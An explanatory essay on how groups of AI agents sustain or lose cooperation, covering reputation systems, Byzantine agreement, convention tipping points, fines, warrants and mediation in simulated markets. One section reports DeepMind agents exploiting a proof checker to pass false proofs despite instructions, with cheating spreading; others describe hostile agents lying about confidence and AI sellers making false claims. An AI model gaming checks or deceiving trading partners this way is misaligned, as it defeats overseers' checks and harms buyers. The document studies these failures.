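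Agents need not be designed to be honest to support cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes Hintze and Adami's model of a public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that benefits everyone. AI agents that imitated the players lowered the threshold for cooperation, presumably because when a player stopped contributing, the imitators around that player soon stopped too. All of these results come from models, and the review presents Hintze and Adami's as one that still needs to be tested with people.

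### Twenty agents with reputations

Language models do not calculate average payoffs and copy the winner, so these models may not predict their behavior. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Their instructions described ten as self-interested and ten as altruistic. With a system called RepuNet, the agents formed opinions of their partners, passed on gossip and chose whom to keep dealing with. Without it, they remembered past encounters but did not rate or discuss anyone.

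The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and made investments that the recipient could fail to repay as agreed. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
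| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without RepuNet, the altruistic agents did not stay altruistic. If all agents had equally many encounters, the overall cooperation rate of 9% means that the ten altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time. On the same assumption, the ten self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time with RepuNet. An agent's instructions were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, and the share of "selfish" agents, 50% in both versions, predicted almost nothing about how much the agents cooperated. Two newer models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rates were 95% with RepuNet and 10% and 25% without it.

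In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained 2 extra points by cheating a cooperator but only 1 by cheating another cheat. Under Heller and Mohlin's theorem, agents should be unable to sustain cooperation with these payoffs if even a few of them follow fixed behaviour. But the theorem assumes that agents meet at random, whereas RepuNet's agents could drop a partner. Language models may also cooperate even when cheating would earn them more points. The freedom to choose partners probably helps cooperation a good deal in real markets too.

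Ren, Fu and colleagues did not vary the share of selfish agents, so their experiment can't show how many a system can tolerate. One result suggests there may be a tipping point. With gossip but no reputations, the investment game averaged 26% with a reported spread of 34 percentage points, perhaps because only some runs collapsed, though five runs are too few to be sure.

Conditions in the experiment also favored reputation, because no agent had instructions to lie and none could return under a new name. Removing gossip made little difference, perhaps because 20 agents, unlike buyers in a large market, soon meet one another and can rely on their own experience. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, and agents that seldom warn about bad partners would do little to protect strangers from cheats.

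### A loophole shared by a hundred agents

In 2026 Google DeepMind observed cheating spread among agents that nobody had designed to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 unproved mathematical statements. A program checked each proof, and the first agent to submit an accepted one closed that problem to the others. The agents could post on a public board, send messages and study a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that the system would detect it.

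The agents solved 37 problems correctly in about an hour. Then one of them found a way to make the checker accept false proofs. The library stored these proofs automatically, and other agents learned the method from them. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation, and five more joined in after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. The cheaters made up 14% of the agents, but apparently 48% of the proofs accepted into the library were false, because cheating was much faster than proving anything.

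The cheating stopped when the problems ran out, so the 14% is not a stable level either. Of the 38 agents that noticed the loophole, 14 (37%) used it. If that proportion had held as the news spread, a longer run would have had more than twice as many cheats. The proportion might also have risen. One agent changed its mind after seeing others cheat without consequence, and concluded that the warning was "a bluff". Another saw the problems running out and decided to cheat faster. In both cases, cheating by some agents gave others a reason to cheat, which is the feedback required for a tipping point. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, though all the agents ran on one model and may have been unusually alike.

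Some of the agents that objected examined the false proofs, worked out the method and warned the rest. In the donation game, recognising a cheat matters only because honest participants can then refuse to help it, and these agents had no help to withhold. The checker kept accepting false proofs, and the cheats kept the credit. The objectors sent complaints to what they took to be the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

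## How many hostile agents a group decision can survive

If the hundred agents in the Google DeepMind experiment had voted on whether to throw out the false proofs, the 14 that cheated could have voted too. Any group that makes decisions together has this problem, whether it is choosing an answer for a user or ruling on whether a seller should lose a deposit.

Suppose the members choose between two options by majority, with one vote per account. If all the honest members agree, they win as long as they outnumber the hostile ones, so the group can tolerate almost 50%. But honest members often disagree. If a share *s* of them favours the better option and every hostile member votes against it, the better option wins only while

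*d* / (1 − *d*) < 2*s* − 1,

where *d* is the hostile share. When 60% of the honest members favour the better option, the limit is about 17%, and when 51% do, it is about 2%.

This calculation also assumes that everyone sees the same votes. A marketplace can ensure this by publishing them on its own site. But if agents only message one another, a hostile agent can send each of the others a different vote.

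### Why one liar can defeat two honest members

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied this problem for computers that have to agree on something, such as the time, when some of them may be faulty. It proved that if *m* participants may lie, the honest ones can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3*m* + 1 participants in total, so more than two-thirds of the group must be honest. Four participants can cope with one liar, seven with two, and a hundred with 33. Before this result, people generally assumed that three computers could reach agreement if one was faulty.

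*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retells the problem as a story about generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell each other what he said. Suppose one lieutenant, Basil, receives the order "attack", but the other, Leo, tells him the order was "retreat". Either Leo or the commander is lying, and Basil cannot tell which. If Leo is the liar, Basil must attack, because the plan requires honest lieutenants to obey an honest commander. If the commander is the liar, Basil receives the same messages, so he attacks in that case too.

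Leo is in the same position if he receives the order "retreat" and hears from Basil that it was "attack", so he has to retreat. A lying commander can therefore make one honest lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders. Further discussion does not help, because the liar can keep telling each of them a consistent story.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants now has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If the commander is honest and one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant has two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are honest and pass on what they received, so they all see the same three reports and make the same decision. The generals need one more round of messages than there are liars.

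The proof for larger groups builds on the case of three. If some method let 30 generals cope with ten liars, three generals could each simulate ten of them and use the method to cope with one liar among the three, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit stays the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Signatures remove the limit of a third. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, Basil and Leo can show each other what they received. If he sent them different orders, they see his signature on both, know that he lied, and both follow a plan they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. Honest members can therefore agree on what each participant said, however many liars there are. If they then take a majority vote, they still have to outnumber the liars. This fits a later note on the work of Pease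 and colleagues, which gives a figure of 2*m* + 1 participants for signed messages.

Software can sign messages easily, so AI agents don't have to accept the one-third limit on hostile agents. But agents often pass on a summary of what another agent wrote, and the original signature doesn't cover the summary. An agent that relies on such summaries faces the one-third limit again, as it would with unsigned messages.

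Agreement also does not make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system whose computers all take a reading from one faulty radar. Their method ensures the computers use the same reading, but the reading may still be meaningless.

### Groups that cannot agree on a number

These theorems show that a method of reaching agreement exists, but they don't show that a group of agents will find it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents running on two small open models from Alibaba could reach agreement. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of these numbers. In each round, the agents proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The honest agents had no preference about which number won.

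Even without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Telling the agents that some of the others might be hostile, when none were, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Suspicion therefore harmed group decisions too, as it did honest sellers on Amazon.

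Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running on the larger model. A single hostile agent, 11% of the group, made the success rate collapse. Most failures occurred because time ran out before the group agreed. The groups seldom settled on an invalid number.

The honest agents failed to agree because they had no common rule for choosing a number. If they had all adopted the middle number from the previous round, they would have agreed at once. The Byzantine generals result cannot explain these failures, because the hostile agents had to send everybody the same message.

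Hostile agents also had a good deal of power over when the game ended, because it stopped only when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop. If the hostile agents never voted to stop, six of the eight honest agents had to do so when there was one hostile agent, seven when there were two, and all eight when there were three or four. Five hostile agents could block a decision forever. A stall is probably less harmful than a wrong decision when a group is deciding whether to make a large payment, but when it is deciding whether to ban a swindler, a stall lets the swindler stay.

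In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave agents a rule for the same kind of game. They ran 15 honest agents on a very small model from Meta and added hostile agents that pushed the numbers up or down. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven hostile ones. But in one set of tests, with ten runs for each number of hostile agents, the groups agreed in seven runs with no hostile agents, one run with two and three runs with four. More rounds did not help groups with six or nine hostile agents reach agreement.

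A program discarded extreme proposals before the agents saw them. If up to *m* agents might be hostile, it removed the *m* lowest and the *m* highest numbers. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 27, and two hostile ones propose 0 and 49. Removing two numbers from each end leaves 22, 23 and 25. If the hostile agents instead propose 0 and 1, the remaining numbers are 20, 22 and 23. A hostile number can survive only if at least one honest number is as low or lower and at least one is as high or higher, so it cannot pull the group outside the range of honest proposals.

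With this filter, the groups agreed almost every time. The filter helped even when there were no hostile agents, raising the success rate from 60% to 100% in ten runs, probably because it left the agents with fewer numbers to choose from. It also kept working with more hostile agents than the theory allows, but Anand and Pappas warn that the hostile agents they tested were easy to stop. Hostile agents that proposed numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals could have escaped the filter.

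### Right answers with six hostile members out of seven

In November 2025, by contrast, Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven agents could still reach correct answers when six were "malicious". On school mathematics problems, the groups were right 70 to 90% of the time, depending on which agents could communicate with which. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, their accuracy ranged from 10 to 90%.

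But the "malicious" agents had the same instructions to be helpful as the seventh agent, and were not trying to deceive anybody. They ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older and weaker than the seventh agent's GPT-4o mini. In the group where every agent could talk to every other, 63% of the answers to the mathematics problems were right before any discussion. Even if the stronger agent got everything right, the six others must have been right about 57% of the time. The researchers also used only ten questions per subject, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones did not.

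Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to agents that were more confident. In one version, they estimated each agent's confidence from the internal activity of its model. The group's final answer was right every time, even though only one of the seven agents started with the right answer and the other six were wrong. But this method requires access to the inside of each agent's model, which a swindler would probably not allow. In the other version, the agents stated how confident they were, and a swindler can lie about that.

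*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which hostile agents gave a weak model's answers and claimed to be 100% confident. It compared the confidence method with one in which each agent judged the others' answers, discarded up to three that seemed worse than its own, and then reconsidered its answer. The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after discussion in groups of seven where every agent could talk to every other.

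| Questions | Members | Trusting stated confidence | Judging each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (contest mathematics) | 4 strong, 3 hostile | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 hostile | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| Common sense (GPT-5 as strong model) | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 hostile | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH (school contest problems) | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 hostile | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |

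With the confidence method, one liar in seven could ruin a group that would have done much better without discussion. Three liars in seven did little damage when the agents judged the answers themselves. The strong agents in the first row ran on GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, so more capable agents still have this problem if they trust what others say about themselves.

The second method worked because the agents could check the answers. An agent that can follow a proof doesn't need to know how many others accept it, and one correct answer can persuade everyone who sees it. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, the agents had nothing to check, since 17 was as good a choice as 31 and only agreement counted. Agents in that position have to rely on each other, so hostile members can do much more harm.

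When answers can be checked, the limit depends on how much work checking takes and how accurate it is, rather than on a majority. If a share *d* of the proposed answers is wrong, an agent that checks them in random order will check 1/(1 − *d*) on average to find a right one. That is seven answers when six-sevenths are wrong and 100 when 99% are. An agent might easily check that many sums, but the maintainers of curl could not have checked that many bug reports to find each valid one.

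Suppose the agent accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. By the filter formula, if six-sevenths of the answers it receives are wrong, about 23% of those it accepts are wrong. A loophole in the check removes this protection, as it did in the DeepMind experiment. Lee and colleagues' liars only repeated a weak model's mistakes, and hostile agents that wrote persuasive false proofs might have done better.

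### A few ratings from someone trustworthy

Many group decisions fall between these extremes. A buyer can't check a seller's honesty as she would a sum, but the question has a right answer that somebody could find with enough effort. In one such case, a crowd of raters judges a large number of items, and a manager can evaluate a few herself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that she can pick out almost all of the good items, with few bad ones among them, even if most of the raters are dishonest and working together. The number she has to evaluate does not grow with the total number of items.

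Suppose that 20 of 100 raters are honest and the other 80 form four gangs of 20, each of which praises its friends' goods and condemns everyone else's. The manager sees five equal groups, each in internal agreement, and can't tell from the ratings alone which one is honest. She then inspects ten randomly chosen items and compares her verdicts with each group's. A gang that lies on 30% of the items has only about a 3% chance (0.7 to the tenth power) of matching her on all ten. With 20 items, the chance is below 0.1%. These figures are the same whether there are a thousand items or a million.

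A gang could escape detection by lying about very few items, but then it would do little harm. The result holds only if raters don't know which items the manager will inspect and she judges those items correctly. It also requires enough honest raters who each do enough rating, and the amount of rating needed rises steeply as the share of honest raters falls. If 1% of the raters were honest, there could be up to a hundred groups to tell apart instead of five.

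For a marketplace, this suggests secretly buying from some sellers and giving more weight to customers whose ratings match the quality of what arrived. This method would have helped against Amazon's paid reviewers, who each rated many products, but not against someone who used a new account for every review.

### How a committed minority changes a convention

A group can also reach a decision without a vote or discussion. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes conventions as choices between equivalent options, where people benefit from choosing what others choose. For example, Spanish writers preferred "sólo" to "solo" as the word for "only" for almost a century, then switched back quickly in the 2010s. Agents that trade also need conventions, such as whether to pay before or after delivery.

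Researchers study conventions with the naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen players pick a name for the same thing without consulting each other. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. The population normally settles on one name, even though no player sees what the whole population is doing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of 24 AI agents also settle on one name. The agents could choose from ten letters and remembered their last five encounters. With three of the four models tested, they agreed within about 15 rounds.

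A committed minority is a set of agents that always push the same behaviour and never adapt to the others. In the naming game, they use the same new name in every encounter, however many points they lose. An ordinary agent that happens to meet several of them may switch to the new name and then pass it on to others.

A simple invented model shows why this produces a tipping point. Suppose every ordinary agent looks at the names its last five partners used and adopts the more common one. If a share *x* of the population uses the new name, let *F*(*x*) be the chance that at least three of five random partners use it. If a share *p* is committed, the share using the new name in the next round is

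*p* + (1 − *p*)*F*(*x*).

The tipping point is between 16 and 17% of the population committed to the new name. With 15% committed, the name spreads to about 20% of the population and stops. With 17%, it keeps spreading, but slowly at first, taking 27 rounds to reach 49% and only four more to reach 98%. Anyone who watched only the first 20 rounds would probably have expected the old name to survive.

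The tipping point changes greatly if the agents slightly prefer one name. The table shows what share of agents must be committed, depending on how many times an agent must see the new name before using it.

| Sightings needed, out of five | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% |

The first and last rows can describe the same population. Agents that adopt a name after seeing it two times in five will abandon it only after seeing the alternative four times in five. Because of this small preference, 3% of the population can switch the rest to the preferred name, but it takes 40% to switch them back.

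Estimates of how large a committed minority must be to change a convention among people also vary. In a model of the naming game by Xie and colleagues (2011), about 10% is enough. In Centola and colleagues' (2018) experiment with human groups, it took about 25%. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical thresholds from 10 to 40%, and real cases of linguistic and social change in which the minority may have been as small as 0.3%. In the real cases, though, it is hard to know whether the minority caused the change or joined it early.

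Ashery and colleagues found an even wider range among AI agents. Depending on the model and on which of two letters the population was using, the committed group had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to switch it to the other letter. One model needed no committed agents in one direction, because the population abandoned the weaker letter by itself. The researchers could not have predicted all of this by testing agents one at a time, because agents with no initial preference between two letters developed one after a few encounters.

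*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared more conventions, using four other models. With a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents were enough to move the whole population from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. These thresholds come from a mathematical model of large populations, which the researchers checked against simulations. In small groups, chance can make the threshold differ considerably from one run to the next.

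Flint and colleagues also found that passing through an intermediate convention sometimes lowered the requirement, though fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate step needed a smaller total than the direct change. So an operator can't establish how stable a convention is by testing it against a single rival. The threshold also depends on the model, so an update to the agents could change it without any new hostile agents.

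### Why honesty may behave differently

The words in these experiments were all worth the same, so the results don't show that 3% of dishonest agents could turn a whole market dishonest. An agent that switched gave up only the habit of matching its partners, and once every agent had switched, they all earned as much as before. Flint and colleagues note this limit. In a market, honesty and cheating bring in different amounts of money, which can move the threshold either way. Where cheating pays better, it can spread by imitation without any committed minority.

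Swindlers also have a different goal from committed agents in the naming game, who succeed when everyone does as they do. Swindlers gain by doing something their victims don't, and they would be worse off if everyone copied them, because nobody would be left to trust them. They therefore have little reason to convert others, though someone who wanted to wreck a market might.

Commitment would also be more expensive in a real market. In these games, agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. If only 3% of the population uses the new word, a committed agent loses about 45 points per encounter on average. The points were worth nothing, so it could keep losing them indefinitely. In a real market, an agent that insisted on unusual terms would lose sales, and its operator would have to cover the losses until the other agents accepted those terms.

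Honest agents can also defend themselves. Ye and Zino point out that groups often enforce norms by punishing people who break them, whereas conventions need no such enforcement. The agents in the naming game were anonymous and remembered only a few encounters, so they could neither recognise nor avoid the committed agents. Members of a market with lasting identities and reputations can do both.

The experiments probably apply better to the conventions that a market's honesty depends on. If most sellers expect payment before delivery, a buyer who insists on paying afterwards may find nobody to trade with, even if paying afterwards would be safer for her. A small group might move a population of agents from one convention to another when the two seem equally good. The agents would be no less honest, but the new convention might make them easier to cheat.

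## Penalties, warranties and mediation

When buyers pay before delivery, a seller who sends nothing keeps the money. The system's operator can try to recover the money through a fine, a refund or a forfeited deposit. If that makes cheating unprofitable, sellers who care only about profit will stop cheating, and the system can tolerate many more of them.

### How large a fine can be

Let *g* be a cheat's gain from a deception and *p* the chance that the operator catches him. A fine of *F* costs him *pF* on average, so it deters him only if

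*F* > *g*/*p*.

Operators also make mistakes. If an honest seller earns *h* on a sale and has a chance *f* of a wrongful fine, she will stay only if

*F* < *h*/*f*.

In an invented example, *g* is 20, *p* is 0.2, *h* is 5 and *f* is 0.01, so any fine between 100 and 500 deters cheats without driving out honest sellers. If the operator has worse evidence, so that *p* is 0.03 and *f* is 0.05, a fine must exceed 667 to deter cheats, but honest sellers leave once it passes 100, so no fine does both.

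A workable fine exists only if *p*/*f* exceeds *g*/*h*. Since cheating here earns four times as much as an honest sale, the operator must be more than four times as likely to fine a cheat as an honest seller. In the second case it fines honest sellers more often than cheats, so a larger fine doesn't help. The lower limit on the fine is slightly too low for a seller who could trade honestly instead, because she risks a wrongful fine either way. If *g* is her extra gain from cheating, the fine must exceed *g*/(*p* − *f*), which is about 105 in the first case.

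Neither limit depends directly on how many sellers cheat, but that number can affect *p*. Suppose the fine is 200, so *p* must exceed 10% to deter cheating, and the operator's staff can catch at most 20 cheating sellers a week. If 150 sellers each cheat once a week, *p* is 13%, so cheating loses money and the number of cheating sellers falls. If 250 do, *p* is 8%, so cheating is profitable, more sellers try it and *p* falls further. The tipping point is 200 cheating sellers, or 20% of a marketplace with 1,000 sellers. Doubling either the fine or the staff would raise it to 40%.

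The operator must also be able to collect the fine, which is hard when sellers leave no deposit and can easily create new identities. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (2026) models buyers who default on payments, and assumes that a defaulter cannot return at no cost under a new identity with the same credit.

### Who pays for a refund

Refunds raise the share of cheats that buyers will tolerate. In the earlier example, where a buyer gains 10 or loses 90, the break-even share *d*\* was 10%. If the marketplace refunds nine in ten victims, the average loss to a cheated buyer falls to 9 and *d*\* rises to 10/19, or about 53%. But refunds deter cheats only if the cheats have to pay for them.

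Eachnet, a Chinese marketplace modelled on eBay, paid refunds itself. From October 2001 it gave cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, which covered the full price of 98% of completed sales. Eachnet later began warning guilty sellers. The warnings carried no fine, but a third one meant a ban. In September 2002 Eachnet lowered the maximum refund to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan of any loss.

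Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, found that when buyer protection on Eachnet was more generous, sellers received less positive feedback and more warnings, and there were fewer sellers and listings. They explain this with a model in which protected buyers are willing to pay more, and the higher prices attract more sellers who will cheat if it is profitable. Eachnet did not assign protection at random, so other differences between sales may explain part of the result.

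eBay had better results. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, estimate that its buyer protection raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 2.9%, because sellers improved their quality and more low-quality sellers left. One possible reason for the difference is that Eachnet had no secure online payment system. Buyers and sellers exchanged money between themselves, so Eachnet had no easy way to recover a refund from the seller.

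### A stake on each claim

A warrant is money that a seller deposits to back a claim about the goods, and the buyer receives it if the claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested warrants in a simulated marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, with ten sellers and ten buyers running on GPT-4o. It ran each version of the market five times, with ten rounds per run.

High-quality goods cost 4 to make and sold for 8. Low-quality goods cost 2 to make, so a seller who passed one off as high quality gained an extra 2. The warrant put 8 at stake, so by the formula it deters cheating if the chance of a successful challenge exceeds 2/8, or 25%. Buyers learned the true quality after the purchase and could challenge a false claim for 1. Challenging left them 7 better off, so a deceived buyer who would have lost 4 without a warrant gained 3 instead. In theory, buyers who always challenged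 could therefore tolerate any share of deceptive sellers, as long as those sellers gave warrants.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Warrants can also deter a seller who is about to leave, because the seller can still lose a stake even when a bad rating no longer matters. When the researchers asked sellers in a ratings-only market to imagine that it was the last round, all of them said they would sell low quality.

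However, the comparison is unfair to ratings. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating never prevented a sale. For the same reason, a seller could have made a false claim without a warrant and still sold the goods. Warrants should therefore not have deterred a seller who cared only about profit, and the improvement is probably partly due to how GPT-4o reacts to rules.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because deception with ratings alone varied widely within the study. Sellers listed about 132 deceptive goods per run in one set of tests, but only 7 to 10 in another, where they could message one another and received bad financial news. When that news was about a price war, warrants hardly helped, with 8.0 deceptive sales per run against 9.8 without them.

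Another experiment favours enforcement over reputation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services, such as repairs, where customers can't tell how much work they need. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1. In single-round markets with no rules, customers never hired self-interested experts. When experts had to solve the customer's problem, every customer took part, though self-interested experts still overcharged.

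Reputation had no consistent effect in markets that lasted 16 rounds. When customers could recognise experts they had used before, the customers' total gains fell from $160 to $55 if the experts were self-interested, but rose from $103 to $184 if the experts had no stated goal. The liability rule did better partly because the software enforced it perfectly (*p* = 1 and *f* = 0 in the notation used for the fine), which no real court does.

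### Penalties without proof

A marketplace often can't verify whether a product is waterproof or organic, and has to rely on customers' complaints alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. They simulated markets of 30 AI sellers with products from real catalogues, using four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. When sellers under competitive pressure were told to be honest, 63 to 80% of the claims they added were still false.

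Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a penalty for every complaint also hurts honest sellers. Yang and colleagues' rule lowers a seller's rating only for the part of its complaint rate above about 7.5%. The penalty is heavier for highly rated sellers, because customers check their claims less carefully and complain less often when misled. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. Forgiving a normal level of complaints brings *f* close to zero, which practically removes the upper limit on the penalty.

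But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when, after their rating fell, the software also added a note telling them to reverse whatever they had changed. With a lasting version of this note, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. These agents apparently did not understand why they were losing money, although the formula for a fine assumes that a cheat does.

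A swindler has no reason to give his agent such a note. The penalty still protects buyers from him, because a low rating reduces his sales. The exposure share can therefore fall even if the supply share does not.

A careful liar could keep complaints just within the level the platform forgives. Yang and colleagues calculate that a liar who did this perfectly would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. The rule fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. Fines fail for the same reason when *p* is close to *f*.

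The share of liars also matters. The platform estimates the normal complaint rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which Yang and colleagues say is reliable as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If liars became the largest group, the platform might treat their complaint rate as normal and forgive it, which would encourage more lying. Yang and colleagues did not vary the share of liars, so nobody has tested whether this produces a tipping point.

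### A mediator among 18 traders

A mediator can prevent cheating instead of punishing it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a barter market with 18 traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. A trader who accepted a trade could take the partner's goods and send nothing back. If both traders used the mediator, it exchanged their goods simultaneously, so neither could cheat.

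The researchers compared mediation with seven alternatives over 200 rounds each. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, they added hostile agents that always cheated, raising the hostile share of the market to 18%, 31% and 47%. The table shows the average benefit per honest trader in each 50-round period.

| Rule | No hostile agents | 18% | 31% | 47% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
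| Traders can drop partners | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Traders pay to punish others | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

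Traders gained 29% more with mediation than with communication alone. They used a mediator for 58% of their trades, and nobody cheated in the unmediated trades, perhaps because a trader who distrusted a partner could always insist on mediation.

The market did not collapse under any of the rules. Even with communication alone, the benefit fell by only 11% as the hostile share rose from zero to 47%. But the experiment made collapse unlikely, because the honest traders could not leave, each had a record of which partners had cheated, and agents that cheat every time are easy to recognise. The hostile share also always rose with time, so we can't separate its effect from that of the traders' learning, which may explain why the benefit rose under mediation.

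The court and the private punishments did badly even before any hostile agents arrived, so the rules themselves seem to have been a burden. Victims had to pay a fee to complain to the court and risked a fine if it rejected the complaint. Agreeing on a contract took several steps, and traders completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone.

Contracts did much better in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six AI players, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0% (everyone cheats) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the players scored 7% without special rules, 23 to 32% with reputation, 70% with mediation and 80% with contracts. The players had to agree on only one contract per game, and the software enforced it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that reputation is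 harder to use because all other players have to judge past disputes correctly.

Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with hostile agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, testing six versions of the agents' instructions. In the most effective version, the agents mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving his best offers for someone else. They also made attractive offers they did not intend to honour. This reduced the honest traders' total benefit by 13.3%, to 1,350.

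That figure may be largely due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each version only once. In another version, agents told to sabotage the market raised the honest traders' benefit by 14%. The researchers also did not try the strongest attack on the other rules, so we don't know whether mediation resists it better than communication alone. They did not test an agent that trades honestly for 100 rounds to prepare for one large theft. The traders apparently voted on the mediator's rules before any hostile agents arrived, so the attackers had no chance to influence the rules.

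### Trusting the enforcer

Each of these rules needs something that the traders cannot provide by themselves. Only the mediation study varied the share of dishonest agents.

| Rule | What it needs from outside | Shares of dishonest agents tested |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants (*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*) | Collateral and a judge who can establish the true quality | Not varied |
| Liability (Erlei and Meub) | A court that can make experts solve the problem | Not varied |
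| Complaint-based penalty (Yang and colleagues) | Evidence from buyers who complain more often when misled | Not varied |
| Contracts (Tewolde and colleagues) | Someone to enforce the agreed payments | Not varied |
| Mediation (Ng and Shen) | A neutral party that can carry out both sides of a trade | 0, 18, 31 and 47%, one run per rule |

One objection is that these rules only move the need for trust from the traders to an institution. A buyer who can't tell whether a seller is honest may be no better at judging a mediator, and a corrupt mediator can harm everyone who uses it. A platform may also earn money from the fakes it is supposed to remove. The experiments avoid this problem because their judges and mediators are software and are never bribed.

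However, one accountable institution is easier to check than thousands of strangers. An auditor could submit disputes with known answers to a marketplace's court and estimate *p* and *f* from its decisions, but she would need many cases. If the court wrongly fined one of 100 honest sellers in the test, its true rate of wrongful fines could still be as high as 5%, and at that rate no fine would work in the example above. An institution also usually has a lasting name and assets to lose, unlike a seller who can return under a new name.

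This reply seems right where outsiders can see the evidence and traders can trade elsewhere. It is weaker where one company runs the market, judges the disputes and keeps the records. Eachnet handled nearly 90% of online trade between Chinese consumers at the time, so a buyer who distrusted its decisions had few alternatives.
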